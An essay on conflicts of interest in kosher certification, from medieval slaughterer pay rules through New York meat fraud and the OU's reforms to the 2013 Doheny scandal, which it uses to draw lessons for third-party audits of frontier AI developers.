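# Kosher certification as a model for third-party audits of AI developers

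## How kosher certification and AI audits work

Kosher certification is a private inspection business. A food company pays an organization of rabbis and food specialists to check its ingredients and its plant. If both satisfy Jewish dietary law, the company may print the organization's symbol on the label. More than 300 such agencies compete in the United States. The law professor Timothy Lytton wrote for the Cato Institute in 2013 that over 10,000 American companies made kosher products.

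Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also begun to let in outside inspectors. Kosher certifiers and AI auditors are both private bodies paid to check, on the public's behalf, something the public cares about but cannot observe, such as whether a cookie contains animal fat or whether a company keeps dangerous AI systems under control. Both have a conflict of interest when the company they inspect chooses and pays them, because the fee may distort a judgment that other people rely on.

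### What makes food kosher

The Hebrew word "kosher" means fit or proper. The rules in *Kosher Food*, a primer from OU Kosher, the certification arm of the Orthodox Union (OU), start with species. Mammals must chew their cud and have split hooves, so beef and lamb are allowed but pork is not. Fish must have fins and scales, which excludes all shellfish. A trained slaughterer must kill cattle and poultry with a perfectly smooth blade. An inspector then examines the organs for defects, and workers soak and salt the meat to draw out the blood. The rules also forbid cooking or eating meat and milk together. Food that contains neither, and that never touched meat or dairy equipment while hot, is "pareve" and can be eaten with either.

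Much of the difficulty of keeping a modern factory kosher comes from its equipment. Jewish law treats a hot pan as absorbing what cooks in it and passing it on to the next dish, so even carrots are not kosher if they are cooked in a pan that recently held pork. A plant that switches from non-kosher to kosher production may therefore have to "kosherize" its machinery first, typically with scalding water or intense heat.

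Shoppers can't tell from the ingredient label whether a food is kosher. The label doesn't show what was previously made on the same equipment. American rules also let manufacturers leave out some processing aids, such as the oils that keep bread from sticking to a pan. Glycerin can come from vegetable oil or animal fat, and the word "flavors" may cover 50 ingredients.

### One factory, from application to withdrawal

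A plant that wants to sell a product under the OU symbol first sends the agency a list of its ingredients and their suppliers. Staff check the list for problems, such as an ingredient that conflicts with the label the plant wants. OU Kosher's account of the application process gives the example of a barbecue sauce that could not be labeled pareve if its artificial sweetener contained dairy. Staff also check for missing ingredients. If a yogurt maker lists neither gelatin nor carrageenan, it has probably left something out, and gelatin is usually not kosher. Flavors take the most work, since one flavor may have 30 components, some of them flavors themselves, and tracing them all can mean researching over a hundred ingredients.

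According to OU Kosher's *Steps for Kosher Certification*, the company next pays a processing fee and travel costs before a field representative tours the plant and sends a written report to headquarters. A rabbinic coordinator there, who manages the account, tells the company whether the OU can certify it and what it would have to change.

If the agency agrees to certify the plant, it signs a contract with the company. Schedule A of the contract lists the ingredients the plant may use, and Schedule B lists the products that may carry the kosher symbol. Special instructions cover shared equipment. According to OU Kosher's *Kosher Certification Cost And Procedures*, the fee depends on how far the representative has to travel, how often he must visit, how complex the plant is and how many products it makes. The process takes about three months on average.

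The website Kosher Quest reproduces a sample contract from Star-K, a Baltimore certification agency. Star-K's representatives may enter the client company's facilities during production hours, inspect purchase invoices, and see all formulas and manufacturing procedures, though not the exact percentages. The company may not introduce a new ingredient without approval. In return, Star-K promises to keep the company's trade secrets confidential.

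After that, a supervisor (in Hebrew, *mashgiach*) checks that the plant sticks to the lists, usually through periodic visits. In *OU Recommendations for Vaad HaKashrus Supervision*, Rabbi Yaakov Luban (2007) considers a monthly visit generally enough for a factory, because factories buy in bulk and their ingredients last. He recommends at least one visit a week for bakeries and pizza shops, which turn over their stock faster. For meat, he wants a supervisor present during all hours of operation and locks or seals on the meat overnight, because kosher meat costs so much more than non-kosher meat.

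Periodic visits rely on what rabbis call *mirsas*, the fear of getting caught. They have to be unpredictable, and in OK Kosher's *Why Are Kosher Inspection Visits Unannounced?*, another agency won't tell clients even how many visits to expect in a year. The visiting supervisor reports what he finds and leaves the decision to the coordinator. Luban adds that no fixed frequency creates enough fear in everyone, because the effect depends on the person's character, what he stands to lose, and whether he could easily find another job.

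Some production needs a supervisor on site the whole time, mostly where records wouldn't reveal a breach. OU Kosher's *The RFR Who Wouldn’t Leave* (2017), whose title refers to a rabbinic field representative, describes a baker who wanted to make a dairy-free pie in a dairy plant. Paperwork could not establish which pans the workers had used or whether anyone had kosherized the oven. The baker gave up and accepted a dairy label, although the pie contained no dairy. Wine requires supervision from the grape harvest to the bottling. Fish fillets often require it too, because it can be impossible to identify the species once the skin is removed.

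The agency has power over the company because it owns the symbol, which in the OU's case is a registered trademark. Under the Star-K contract, the agency alone decides whether the company has broken the kosher rules. It may withdraw its endorsement immediately and announce the withdrawal publicly, and the company then has ten days to destroy or deface its leftover labels in front of a Star-K representative. A notice in OK Kosher's *Kashrus Advisory* announced that King David, a maker of salami and smoked meats in Queens, had lost its certification because of violations, and that the revocation covered packages already in stores. A withdrawal doesn't always affect products made earlier, though. The Yeshiva World's *OU Withdraws Certification from All Beech-Nut Baby Food* reported that items already bearing the OU symbol remained kosher.

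### Why a trustworthy seller still needs supervision

A basic principle of Jewish law is that one witness is enough on ritual matters. If a slaughterer says he slaughtered an animal properly, others may believe him, and a guest may generally rely on an observant host. The same principle would seem to let customers take a shopkeeper's word without all this checking.

The usual reason for not relying on a shopkeeper's own word is that he profits from the sale. Rabbi Yona Reiss, in *Kashrus of Home Establishments*, traces a long argument over how much this matters. Maimonides, in the twelfth century, permitted people to buy wine, meat, cheese and fish only from sellers with an established reputation for observance. His critic the Ra'avad would have excluded only sellers suspected of eating non-kosher food themselves. Later codes were divided between these two positions. A Lithuanian communal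 enactment, recorded by a seventeenth-century authority, was stricter than both, requiring certification even from sellers with excellent reputations so that nobody would have to draw fine distinctions between sellers. Reiss also cites a contemporary authority, Rabbi Asher Weiss, who argues for outside supervision wherever profit might cloud a seller's judgment.

Reiss concedes that the modern practice is at least partly an extra stringency, so we can't say that Jewish law has always required it. Luban argues on practical grounds that relying on an observant owner to supervise himself may be legally defensible but isn't effective, and he points to recent cases in which Sabbath-observant owners sold non-kosher products. Fees can presumably bias certifying agencies and their rabbis in the same way that profit can bias an observant owner.

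### What an AI audit covers

A chatbot's user can't tell from its answers how well the developer protects the model from theft, or what the developer's own tests found before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "assessment" for both verification and evaluation of such things. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analyzing a model or the organization that runs it.

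In a third-party audit, in their sense, an outside body verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information." One natural thing to check is the developer's safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

This is much broader than testing one model, just as a kosher inspection of a plant covers more than an analysis of one jar of sauce. A test might show that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not whether thieves could copy the model, whether employees use a version with fewer safeguards, or whether the company would delay a launch over a bad result. Brundage and colleagues stress that risk arises from software, hardware and governance together, and that a model can do harm without being released to the public.

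A correct audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and they recommend combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. The same idea applies to kosher certification, though recipes usually change much more slowly than AI systems.

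They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. As of January 2026, neither of the top two levels was feasible.

The parallel is imperfect. Kosher agencies apply religious law that rabbis have developed over many centuries, while standards for AI developers are still taking shape. Even with full access, an AI auditor may be unable to explain why a model behaves as it does, because the developer can't fully explain it either. Developers have mostly granted access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

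### When honesty pays

The conflict of interest can be put as a small calculation. Suppose an agency discovers that a client falls short of the standard. If it refuses the client, it loses that client's future fees, F. If it approves the client anyway, it keeps the fees but runs a risk: with probability p the truth comes out, and exposure costs the agency L. Counting only money, honesty pays when

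p × L > F

which is the same as saying that the chance of exposure must be greater than F divided by L. To take invented figures, let F be 100,000 dollars and L be 5,000,000. The threshold is then 2 percent. If the chance of exposure is only 1 percent, a false approval carries an expected loss of 50,000 dollars and saves 100,000, so cheating pays. At 5 percent the expected loss is 250,000 and the agency does better to refuse.

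F means *future* fees because the client often owes the current fee whether it passes or fails. Under the Star-K contract, a company that loses its certification still owes the agreed sum. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) describes a similar rule at Underwriters Laboratories, the product-safety tester, which charged manufacturers the same whether their products passed or failed. These rules are sensible, but a disappointed client can still take its business elsewhere next year.

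The size of L depends a lot on how many other clients the agency has. Suppose that the worst that exposure can do is put the agency out of business, so that it loses the future fees of all its clients. F divided by L is then just this one client's share of the agency's business. With fifty equal clients, that gives the 2 percent above. With two, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 50 percent. An AI auditor with five equal clients would need better than 20 percent, and there are few frontier AI developers to go around. (Lawsuits could make L larger than this. If customers forgive or forget, it will be smaller.)

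Reiss, who heads the rabbinical court of the Chicago Rabbinical Council, itself a certification agency, admits that the subject is awkward for him to write about. He gives three reasons why a fee generally shouldn't corrupt an agency. The first is that the price depends on the supervision and not on the amount of food sold. But the council's 2008 *Contract* for a caterer set a fee of $2.25 per plate with a minimum of $350 per function, so above that minimum the council earned more when the caterer served more. The contract did forbid the caterer to dismiss the supervisor without the council's approval. Reiss's second reason is that the agency gets its money even if its supervisors order all the food thrown out. That protects the current fee, but the agency could still lose the renewal. His third reason is that the agency answers mainly to a community that wants strictness, which is a real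 consideration and amounts to saying that L is large.

The individual supervisor faces a version of the same calculation, in which F is his own wages. Luban calls it self-evident that the agency should preferably pay him, but says insurance considerations generally make this unworkable for supervisors who spend much or all of their time at one establishment.

The calculation leaves out motives such as conscience and professional pride. A supervisor who believes that passing non-kosher food would lead other people into sin has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on p. Lytton reports that early employees of Underwriters Laboratories stayed for lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere because they believed in fire safety. The calculation also assumes that the agency knows the client has failed, but even an inspector who isn't tempted to cheat can miss the dairy sweetener.

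## New York: from kosher meat fraud to salaried inspectors

In 1925 New York City's market regulators, the Department of Markets, judged that 40 percent of the city's supposedly kosher meat was really non-kosher. Community groups and trade associations put the figure between 50 and 65 percent. *Kosher*, Lytton's (2013) history of American kosher certification, gives both estimates. They are rough, but even by the lowest, a shopper who paid extra for kosher meat had about a two-in-five chance of not getting it.

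The supervising rabbis were often no help, because the slaughterhouses and butchers they supervised paid them. One night in 1933, city and federal officials and two Orthodox rabbis followed a truck belonging to Jacob Branfman & Son, a leading maker of kosher delicatessen meats. An oilcloth flap hid the company's name on the truck. The truck picked up barrels at a meat-cutting plant and drove to the Branfman factory, where the investigators found the company's treasurer receiving thirteen barrels of non-kosher brisket. According to one account Lytton cites, the factory's supervising rabbis had gone along with the fraud for years and tried to cover it up even after the raid.

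The poultry trade was violent as well as dishonest. A distributors' association fixed wholesale prices from 1906 and opened cut-price shops next to retailers who wouldn't cooperate. Bernard Baff, a retailer, testified against it, and in 1911 a court convicted thirteen of its members. Somebody then poisoned Baff's horse and chickens and bombed his summer cottage and one of his stores. In 1914 gunmen shot him dead in Washington Market. Suspicion fell on the distributors, and a Jerusalem Post review of Lytton's book still blames them. But Lytton writes in his chapter that about a hundred rival retailers paid for the murder because Baff bought directly from farmers and undersold them.

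His death didn't end the racketeering. In the 1920s another cartel collected a cent on every pound of wholesale poultry, about $10,000 a week, and used boycotts, beatings and walkouts by the slaughterers against holdouts. JTA's *Grand Jury Indicts 91 for Violating Anti-trust Law in Kosher Poultry Industry* (1929) lists members of the slaughterers' own organization among the accused.

### The old rule on paying slaughterers

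Jewish communities had recognized the conflict of interest in kosher meat centuries earlier. In Talmudic times one man slaughtered the animal, butchered it and sold the meat, so he lost money whenever he admitted to a botched cut or a diseased lung. Medieval rabbis split the job and barred slaughterers from having any financial interest in the sale of the meat. The community council employed the slaughterers, and the meat dealers paid the council.

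Many communities also paid the slaughterer the same amount whether or not the animal turned out to be kosher. Star-K's *In Whom Do We Trust* (2017) traces the rule to Maimonides, who criticized communities that paid slaughterers and inspectors only for kosher results. The *Shulchan Aruch*, the standard code of Jewish law, requires payment regardless of the outcome. An inspector who earns a dollar for every cow he passes and nothing for every cow he fails would lose a dollar each time he honestly reported a doubtful lung, and equal pay removes that loss. Under a later code, the *Aruch HaShulchan*, a knowledgeable and upright person is believed in principle even without such arrangements, so Star-K treats them as precautions against temptation and suspicion.

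Equal pay wouldn't have achieved much if a dealer could have replaced a strict slaughterer with a lenient one, but the council prevented that too. Only its appointees could slaughter, and they kept the post for life unless somebody proved them incompetent or dishonest. Some councils required two slaughterers for cattle, so that each could check the other's knife. A slaughterer therefore lost nothing by failing an animal, either on the day or the following year. (The councils had their own corruption. Some misused the meat taxes, and private collectors bribed the police so that they could charge more than the legal rate.)

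### Why communal control failed in America

The European system depended on the council's legal power to exclude competitors, which American congregations did not have. In 1813 the trustees of Shearith Israel, then New York's only synagogue, refused to reappoint their slaughterer, Jacob Abrahams, after years of complaints. He kept slaughtering and sold the meat to butchers the synagogue hadn't approved. The city passed an ordinance giving the congregation's slaughterer the sole right to seal meat as kosher. Abrahams's allies objected that the ordinance violated religious liberty, and the city repealed it.

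After that, anyone could set up as a slaughterer and earn wages from the meat trade. Members who disliked a congregation's rules could join another one or start their own. The market also outgrew the congregations. New York had about 350 Jews in 1750 and 1.4 million by 1915, and the number of butcher shops advertising kosher meat rose from 1,500 in 1902 to 7,500 in 1930.

The most instructive attempt at reform began in 1888, when eighteen congregations brought over Rabbi Jacob Joseph from Vilna as chief rabbi. To address the conflict of interest, his contract barred him from taking fees for licensing slaughterers or certifying butchers. The money was to go to the congregations' association, which gave him a salary and an apartment. Joseph didn't want the association to charge for supervision at all, but its trustees insisted on a one-cent fee for the lead seal on each chicken.

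Critics compared the penny to a hated Russian tax on kosher meat. Butchers organized against it, and three rabbis who had supervised the trade before Joseph arrived set up a rival court with its own slaughterers. In 1889 Joseph dropped the charge for supervising butchers, but the member synagogues wouldn't cover the deficit. The association then arranged for a group of butchers to pay his salary of $2,500 a year, plus the same amount for each of his supervisors. This made the chief rabbi dependent on butchers' money, which his contract was meant to prevent. In 1895 the butchers got cheaper supervision from his rivals and stopped paying him.

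Later attempts also struggled with money and rabbinic rivalry. In 1912 a citywide body called the Kehillah put 128 butchers under supervision, but most of them never paid the monthly fee. The Kashruth Association was founded in 1932, and after the slaughterers' union threatened to strike on its behalf, its seal appeared on 80 percent of the poultry sold as kosher in the city. But an appeals court threw out the conviction of a man who had sold a chicken without the seal, ruling that the prosecution hadn't shown that the association had legal authority to declare such a chicken non-kosher. By 1940 the share of poultry with the seal had fallen to about 8 percent.

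Public inspectors didn't depend on the butchers for their wages, but there were too few of them. A 1915 state law made it a crime to sell non-kosher meat as kosher with intent to defraud. By the late 1930s the city had six full-time kosher inspectors and the state had ten, for 18,000 establishments. At 1,125 establishments per inspector, five visits every working day would have covered each one about once a year. The state's bureau still reported 425 arrests between 1934 and 1939, with a 75 percent conviction rate. Investigators also found that city inspectors, despite their public wages, were demanding bribes from butchers and extorting money from poultry slaughterhouses that needed their licenses renewed.

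### Why packaged food gave less reason to cheat

Ritual slaughter, inspection and constant supervision make kosher meat expensive to produce, so butchers charge more for it. Because customers can't see the difference, a butcher can sell ordinary meat at the kosher price and keep the extra money.

A factory spreads the cost of supervision over a huge number of packages. In a hypothetical plant that makes 100,000 boxes of cake mix between $500 visits, supervision adds half a cent to each box. Lytton's *The Guru of Kashrut*, published in the Orthodox Union's magazine *Jewish Action*, points out that certified cake mix costs the shopper no more than uncertified mix. A manufacturer therefore has no kosher premium to gain by cheating. It can still gain if a non-kosher ingredient is cheaper or if kosherizing the equipment would interrupt production, but the temptation is usually much smaller than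 a butcher's. Lytton adds that complicated, high-volume production makes honest mistakes more likely.

Meat fraud continued long after certification agencies were established in packaged food, as one would expect if the economics matter this much. In 1986 New York State fined Rachleff Kosher Provisions in Brooklyn a record $1,012,400, according to JTA's *A history of kosher meat scandals* (2013). The company had sold more than 33,000 pounds of non-kosher tongue and about 15,000 pounds of non-kosher brisket and livers as kosher.

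### Rosenberg's Orthodox Union

The Orthodox Union (OU) began certifying packaged foods in the 1920s, with Heinz's vegetarian baked beans among its first products. Most of its competitors were individual rabbis who certified factories on the side. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Kosher Renaissance* says that some of them charged outrageous sums and others never set foot in the factories they approved. Rabbi Berel Wein, who later ran the OU's certification service, says in Jewish Action's *Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, zt"l* that "abysmally low" rabbinic salaries pushed otherwise honorable people into silence and compromise.

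Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg ran the service from 1950 until his death in 1972. Under him, food companies paid the OU's central office, which paid the supervisors. The OU's specialists received fixed salaries whether or not the products they reviewed won certification. Rosenberg also forbade supervisors to accept gifts from clients. The OU and the agencies that copied it came to assign decisions about kosher standards to independent rabbinic experts and the pursuit of new business to administrators. Lytton credits Rabbi Menachem Genack, who took charge in 1980, with much of the professional training and management control.

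The fixed salary revived the medieval rule that a slaughterer should earn the same whatever he finds, so the individual specialist no longer had a stake in the verdict. But Rosenberg couldn't revive the council's monopoly. The OU still had a stake, because a company it turned down could go to another certifier.

The OU's financial stake in keeping any one client became less dangerous as the agency grew. If being caught in a dishonest certification would destroy an agency, honesty is more profitable once the chance of being caught exceeds that client's share of the agency's income. The OU had 37 client companies in 1945 and 475 in 1970. If they had all paid equally, that threshold would have fallen from 2.7 percent to 0.2 percent.

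Over the same period its certified products rose from 184 to more than 2,500, and its supervisors from forty to more than 750. Jewish Action's *Keeping Kosher, Becoming American* gives the same starting figures for 1950, so nearly all of the growth came under Rosenberg, and the number of supervisors grew faster than the number of products. By 2022, though, the OU had some 900 supervisors and managers for 14,000 facilities, about one for every sixteen. Its database of 2.4 million ingredients presumably saves them a lot of work, but an average OU plant now probably gets far less of a supervisor's time than it did in 1970.

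On paper, Rosenberg's arrangement closely resembled Rabbi Joseph's. In both, the fees went to a central body that paid its rabbi a salary. Joseph's collapsed within a few years while Rosenberg's spread across the industry, so separating the inspector from the fee can't fully explain Rosenberg's success. One difference is that the butchers of 1888 saw the fee as a tax, while Rosenberg persuaded food companies that his symbol would make them money. Kosher shoppers were few, he told executives, but they were concentrated in the biggest cities. Higher sales there would win a product better shelf space, where everyone would see it. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines said that sales of its cake mix to ordinary consumers rose 40 percent in the two months after certification.

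### Lytton's five conditions

Lytton attributes the reliability of industrial certification to five features of its market and to a sense of mission among the people who do the work.

Companies won't pay for inspection unless shoppers want it. The market analyst Menachem Lubinsky estimates that certification accounts for 2 to 20 percent of a typical product's sales. Dannon's marketing director claimed that the company sold an extra $2.2 million of yogurt in the two months after the OU certified it. Both figures may be too high, because they come from people who sell kosher marketing or have bought it. But a company that believes them has a reason to put up with a strict agency.

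Agencies compete on reliability, which matters because shoppers who only want a symbol might be satisfied with the cheapest one. To protect their brands, agencies train staff in food chemistry as well as Jewish law, add layers of review, and publish their mistakes. One industry expert described to Lytton "a constant stream of 'fessing up" and thought it helps an agency's reputation, because consumers know that mistakes happen and want to hear about them.

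Interdependence leads competing agencies to check one another's work. Suppose one agency certifies vanilla extract and another certifies the ice cream made with it. If the extract isn't kosher, neither is the ice cream, so the second agency has to make sure the first is careful. Every large agency certifies both ingredients and finished foods, so each checks some of its rivals and is checked by others. A scandal at one agency also damages public confidence in the rest. Interdependence may be the most valuable of the five conditions, because the agency doing the checking has expertise, access to the details and something of its own to lose.

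Five agencies control more than 80 percent of the market. This concentration makes it easier for them to agree on standards, which they do through the Association of Kashrus Organizations, founded in 1985. The association can't punish anyone, but it spreads word of certifiers who fall below the common standard, and those certifiers risk losing clients. Lytton acknowledges that concentration also brings a risk of collusion, but he thinks competition among the big agencies remains fierce.

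The last condition is a core of vigilant consumers. Only about 8 percent of the roughly 12 million Americans who seek out kosher food are religious Jews who eat nothing else, but that is nearly a million people. They read labels closely, phone an agency's hotline when a package marked pareve lists a milk ingredient, and warn others in their communities. They make it more likely that someone will notice an error on a label, but they can't see what happened in the factory.

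Many of the rabbis also believe that eating non-kosher food, even by mistake, damages the soul, and that causing another Jew to eat it is a grave sin. They pray together at trade meetings, live among observant consumers, and often lead congregations, so a supervisor who approved a doubtful product might have to face the people who ate it.

It is hard to say how much each condition contributes, because they arrived more or less together and alongside a product that gave less reason to cheat. Lytton developed the list from two successes, kosher food and the fire-safety work of Underwriters Laboratories, and he says that two examples can't support a general preference for private regulation. He also mentions the credit-rating agencies that gave good ratings to worthless mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They had famous brands, a concentrated market and plenty of demand, so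 those three conditions are evidently not enough. But the raters did not depend on one another's ratings the way kosher agencies depend on one another's certification of ingredients, which is some reason to put more weight on interdependence.

### Star-K's safeguards

Star-K, one of the five large agencies, admits that a certifier with paying clients has a conflict of interest. It starts from the federal rules for food-safety auditors, which bar them from having financial ties to the company they audit or accepting gifts from it, except for a cheap lunch on site during the audit. An administrator at the agency then lists what else a good kosher certifier does.

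Several of the measures keep money from influencing certification decisions. The department that judges compliance has independent authority, and more than one person reviews every approval or refusal. Nobody earns a bonus for signing a client or is penalized for losing one. Fees depend on the work involved, not the client's profits. Staff can put hard questions of Jewish law to the deciding rabbi without naming the company, unless its identity matters to the answer. The agency should also be large enough to lose a major account without cutting staff.

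Under the other items, the certifier publishes its standards and a list of its clients, keeps to a baseline standard in all circumstances, has a firm policy on gifts, and chooses leaders of known integrity. Star-K thinks nonprofit status helps because it brings additional outside scrutiny.

Presenting cases without names is probably the cleverest of these measures, because a rabbi can't favor a big client he can't identify. But it only works if the person who prepares the question describes the facts fairly. The measures come from one administrator's account of good practice, not from an outside audit. Star-K concedes that an agency could follow tight rules on conflicts of interest and still have poor kosher standards. It adds in a footnote that certification works only for businesses with "a culture of rectitude," and that no oversight is effective once someone has set out to defeat the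 system.

### How good is the evidence?

The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* reports that Lytton told a university seminar that kosher fraud is now extremely rare. He relies mainly on figures from the OU and New York State. The OU certifies about half a million products a year. Its legal department investigates about 500 cases of questionable use of the symbol and takes action in about fifty. New York State made more than 3,700 inspections of nearly 900 industrial kosher plants between 2005 and 2010. It found four violations of its kosher fraud law and issued sixteen warnings.

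| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OU investigations | 500 per 500,000 products | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| OU actions | 50 per 500,000 products | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| New York violations | 4 in 3,700 inspections | 0.11% (1 in 925) |
| New York warnings | 16 in 3,700 inspections | 0.43% (about 1 in 230) |

These rates are very low, but neither set measures how often certified food fails to be kosher.

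The OU's figures are self-reported, but Lytton finds them credible, partly because the large agencies also publish several alerts a month about problems with certified products, even though this does some harm to them and their clients. That is a fair point about the agencies' honesty. The bigger problem is that the legal department may mostly be counting misuse of the symbol rather than inspectors' errors. OU Kosher's *Explaining Unauthorized OU Symbols* describes typical cases. A Turkish jelly maker thought the OU's mark was a generic American symbol for kosher food. A supermarket's designers accidentally copied the symbol from a can of peas and carrots. A drinks company deliberately used it after the OU refused certification because the plant pasteurized non-kosher grape drinks on the same equipment. In none of these cases had an OU inspector wrongly approved a product. If most of the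 500 are similar, the table's first two rates divide mostly uncertified products by the number of certified ones, and are poor measures of errors inside certified plants.

Even open misuse of the symbol can go unnoticed for a long time. The Forward's *Orthodox Union Sues Maine Dairy Over Kosher Symbol* reported that a dairy had printed the OU's mark on its milk cartons for years before the OU found out. An unapproved flavoring inside a certified plant would be much harder to spot than a symbol anyone could see on a carton.

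New York's figures are more independent because they come from government inspectors, but those inspectors were enforcing a narrow law. The state replaced its old statute in 2004, after a court struck it down, and Brooklyn Law School's *Kosher Law Protection Act* explains that the new one adopted no definition of kosher. According to Law and Religion Forum's *Second Circuit Upholds NY's Kosher Labeling Statute* (2012), it required sellers to identify who had certified the food but didn't require the state to judge whether a kosher label was correct. A plant could have complied fully while using an ingredient that no rabbi would accept. The visits were also infrequent. Lytton writes that inspectors went to plants several times a year, but 3,700 inspections of 900 plants come to about four per plant over the whole period.

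Both sets also leave out undetected errors. If, hypothetically, inspectors caught one breach in twenty, an observed rate of 0.1 percent would mean a true rate of 2 percent. The real detection rate could be much higher or lower. Measuring it would require an independent back-check, such as having another agency trace every ingredient in a random sample of certified products. The agencies' interdependence leads to somewhat similar checks on ingredients, but the samples aren't random and the results aren't published.

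The 40 percent estimate from 1925 also can't serve as a baseline for these rates, because it concerned meat and the later figures concern factories. Lytton calls his evidence less than conclusive. It does make fraud on the scale of the old meat trade look very unlikely in packaged food, since many people now look for problems and most manufacturers would gain little from cheating. But it isn't enough to determine whether the true error rate is one in ten thousand or one in fifty.

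### Complaints about the agencies, and the record since 2014

Some critics accuse the OU of cutting corners to save money. Others accuse it of selling unnecessary supervision, a temptation that Rosenberg's reform did not remove. The Jerusalem Post reports that the OU has certified laundry detergent, foil and whole fresh fruit. Wein told Lytton that Rosenberg once had three men watching Procter & Gamble make Tide soap. All three were Holocaust survivors who needed jobs. Rosenberg defended soap certification on the grounds that the easy fees helped pay for supervising kosher chickens. More recently, the OU has said that it certifies companies that believe the symbol gives them a competitive advantage, even where the OU itself thinks supervision is unnecessary. Unnecessary supervision doesn't make food less kosher, but it suggests that fees influence what an agency inspects, even if they don't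 influence its verdicts.

Competitors complain about the OU's power in meat, where it has a near-monopoly. Rabbi Don Yoel Levy, director of the rival OK agency, told Lytton that a "mafia" controlled American meat certification and kept other organizations out. Levy has an interest in the matter, but his complaint is what one would expect if market concentration had led to competitors being shut out.

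Triangle-K's reputation is harder to interpret. The agency, which is smaller, certifies Hebrew National hot dogs and has had other national brands as clients, yet many Orthodox Jews consider it unreliable. Industry insiders say that its rulings may be valid under Jewish law but fall below the common standard, and that its oversight is lax. Others say that the big agencies spread these stories to poach its clients. If the insiders are right, observant consumers have learned of the agency's faults but it has stayed in business, presumably because most people who buy the hot dogs don't follow disputes among certifiers. If the big agencies are spreading the stories to win clients, the network that is supposed to expose bad certifiers can also be used against competitors. Both explanations could be partly true.

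Public evidence has become scarcer since Lytton's figures. New York dismissed ten of its eleven kosher inspectors in 2011 because of budget cuts, then raised the penalties for kosher fraud. The bill's sponsor argued, in a notice from the New York State Senate (2012), that higher fines would deter companies now that there were few inspectors. Higher fines might do so, but only for companies that expect to get caught.

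New Jersey kept inspecting, with about 450 on-site kosher inspections in 2018 (State of New Jersey, 2019). The state also reported eleven notices of violation so far in 2019, including a $3,500 penalty against a California company, Avo King, for unauthorized use of a kosher symbol. If every notice came from an inspection, the rate of notices per inspection would be at least about 2 percent, well above New York's. The two rates aren't really comparable, because New Jersey has concentrated on retail businesses, and the state cautioned that a notice doesn't mean the food broke Jewish law.

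The agencies still publish alerts, such as the OU's March 2026 advisory about Reese's Pieces. Since 2014, no scandal in American packaged kosher food seems to have been nearly as bad as those in butcher shops and restaurants. That is encouraging, but New York, the only state that routinely inspected the factories, no longer has the staff to do it.

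## Los Angeles: the Doheny meat market scandal

Fraud in the kosher meat trade continued after reforms made packaged food reliable. In March 2013 a private investigator in Los Angeles filmed workers at Doheny Glatt Kosher Meat Market carrying unidentified boxes into the shop while its rabbinic supervisor was away. Doheny was one of the largest distributors of kosher meat on the West Coast, and the news came out the day before Passover. Critics have since cited the case as an example of what happens when a business pays for its own supervision, though the details fit that explanation less well than one might expect.

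### The keys and the wages

The shop's certifier, the Rabbinical Council of California (RCC), was a nonprofit group of local Orthodox rabbis that supervised about a hundred restaurants, markets and caterers. In a statement five days after withdrawing its certification, the RCC (2013) said that it had kept a full-time supervisor at Doheny and that only he had keys, which were industrial and could not be duplicated. It said the supervisor also numbered and logged the boxes of meat and poultry, and the RCC reviewed invoices for what the shop received and sold.

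Doheny's money paid for the supervisor, directly or indirectly, though it isn't clear whether the shop or the RCC wrote his paycheck. The Jewish Journal, a Los Angeles newspaper, reported that certification could cost a business hundreds or thousands of dollars a month, mostly for the supervisor and partly in fees to the RCC. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Not Strictly Kosher*, from the early 1990s, put the cost for a restaurant at about $23,000 a year and a full-time supervisor's wages at about $1,500 a month, or nearly four-fifths of the total. These supervisors usually also worked as waiters or cashiers, which presumably made the owner their boss for part of the day, whoever paid them.

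The RCC had some power over Doheny's owner, Mike Engelman, because his customers evidently cared who certified the meat. In about 2007 it told the butchers it certified that they could sell only glatt meat. Glatt, Yiddish for "smooth", is stricter than the ordinary kosher rule and requires that the cattle's lungs show no sign of past ulcers. Engelman switched to two other rabbis, a father and son named Weiss, who would certify ordinary kosher meat. The son told the Jewish Journal that Doheny's business suffered, and after about 18 months Engelman accepted the glatt rule and returned to the RCC.

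### Eight boxes at seven in the morning

Eric Agaki, the investigator, dates his video to March 7, although the Jewish Journal at first reported March 12. According to KTLA (2013), which broadcast the footage, it begins at 5:58 a.m. at an unsupervised warehouse in Reseda, in the San Fernando Valley. Agaki followed a vehicle from there to a McDonald's parking lot, where Engelman moved boxes into his own SUV. Engelman then drove to the shop and waited for the supervisor, who arrived at about seven, unlocked the doors and left. According to The Forward's *How Kosher Meat Scandal Exploded in Los Angeles*, about ten minutes after the doors opened an employee unloaded eight boxes containing hundreds of pounds of meat or poultry from the SUV and wheeled them in through the back.

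The supervisor had gone to morning prayers. An RCC administrator told Mati Hurwitz, a student journalist at a local Jewish high school, that supervisors were supposed to pray before work or on the premises, although they could take brief breaks. Morning prayers are held every day, so if the supervisor regularly left for them, Engelman could plan his deliveries around those absences.

Competitors had been complaining about Doheny for years. Daryl Schwartz, who ran a rival shop until 2011, says in the Jewish Journal's *Doheny Kosher scandal* (2013) that from 2010 he repeatedly told the RCC about empty boxes and fraudulent labels and tape. Each time, he says, its kosher administrator promised to look into it. The RCC says it investigated every complaint, found Doheny in full compliance and asked the competitors for evidence. It also says it added the special locks, numbered boxes and invoice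 reviews in response.

Those measures had gaps. Sources told Agaki that Doheny's workers were collecting empty glatt boxes from restaurants, and a box that left the shop full and came back empty might still have carried a genuine number. Checking invoices against sales can also miss smuggled meat, because trimming removes an uncertain amount of weight. Suppose a shop buys 10,000 pounds of meat and normally sells 8,500 after trimming. If it smuggles in 300 pounds and sells 8,800, an inspector may think the butcher just wasted a little less than usual.

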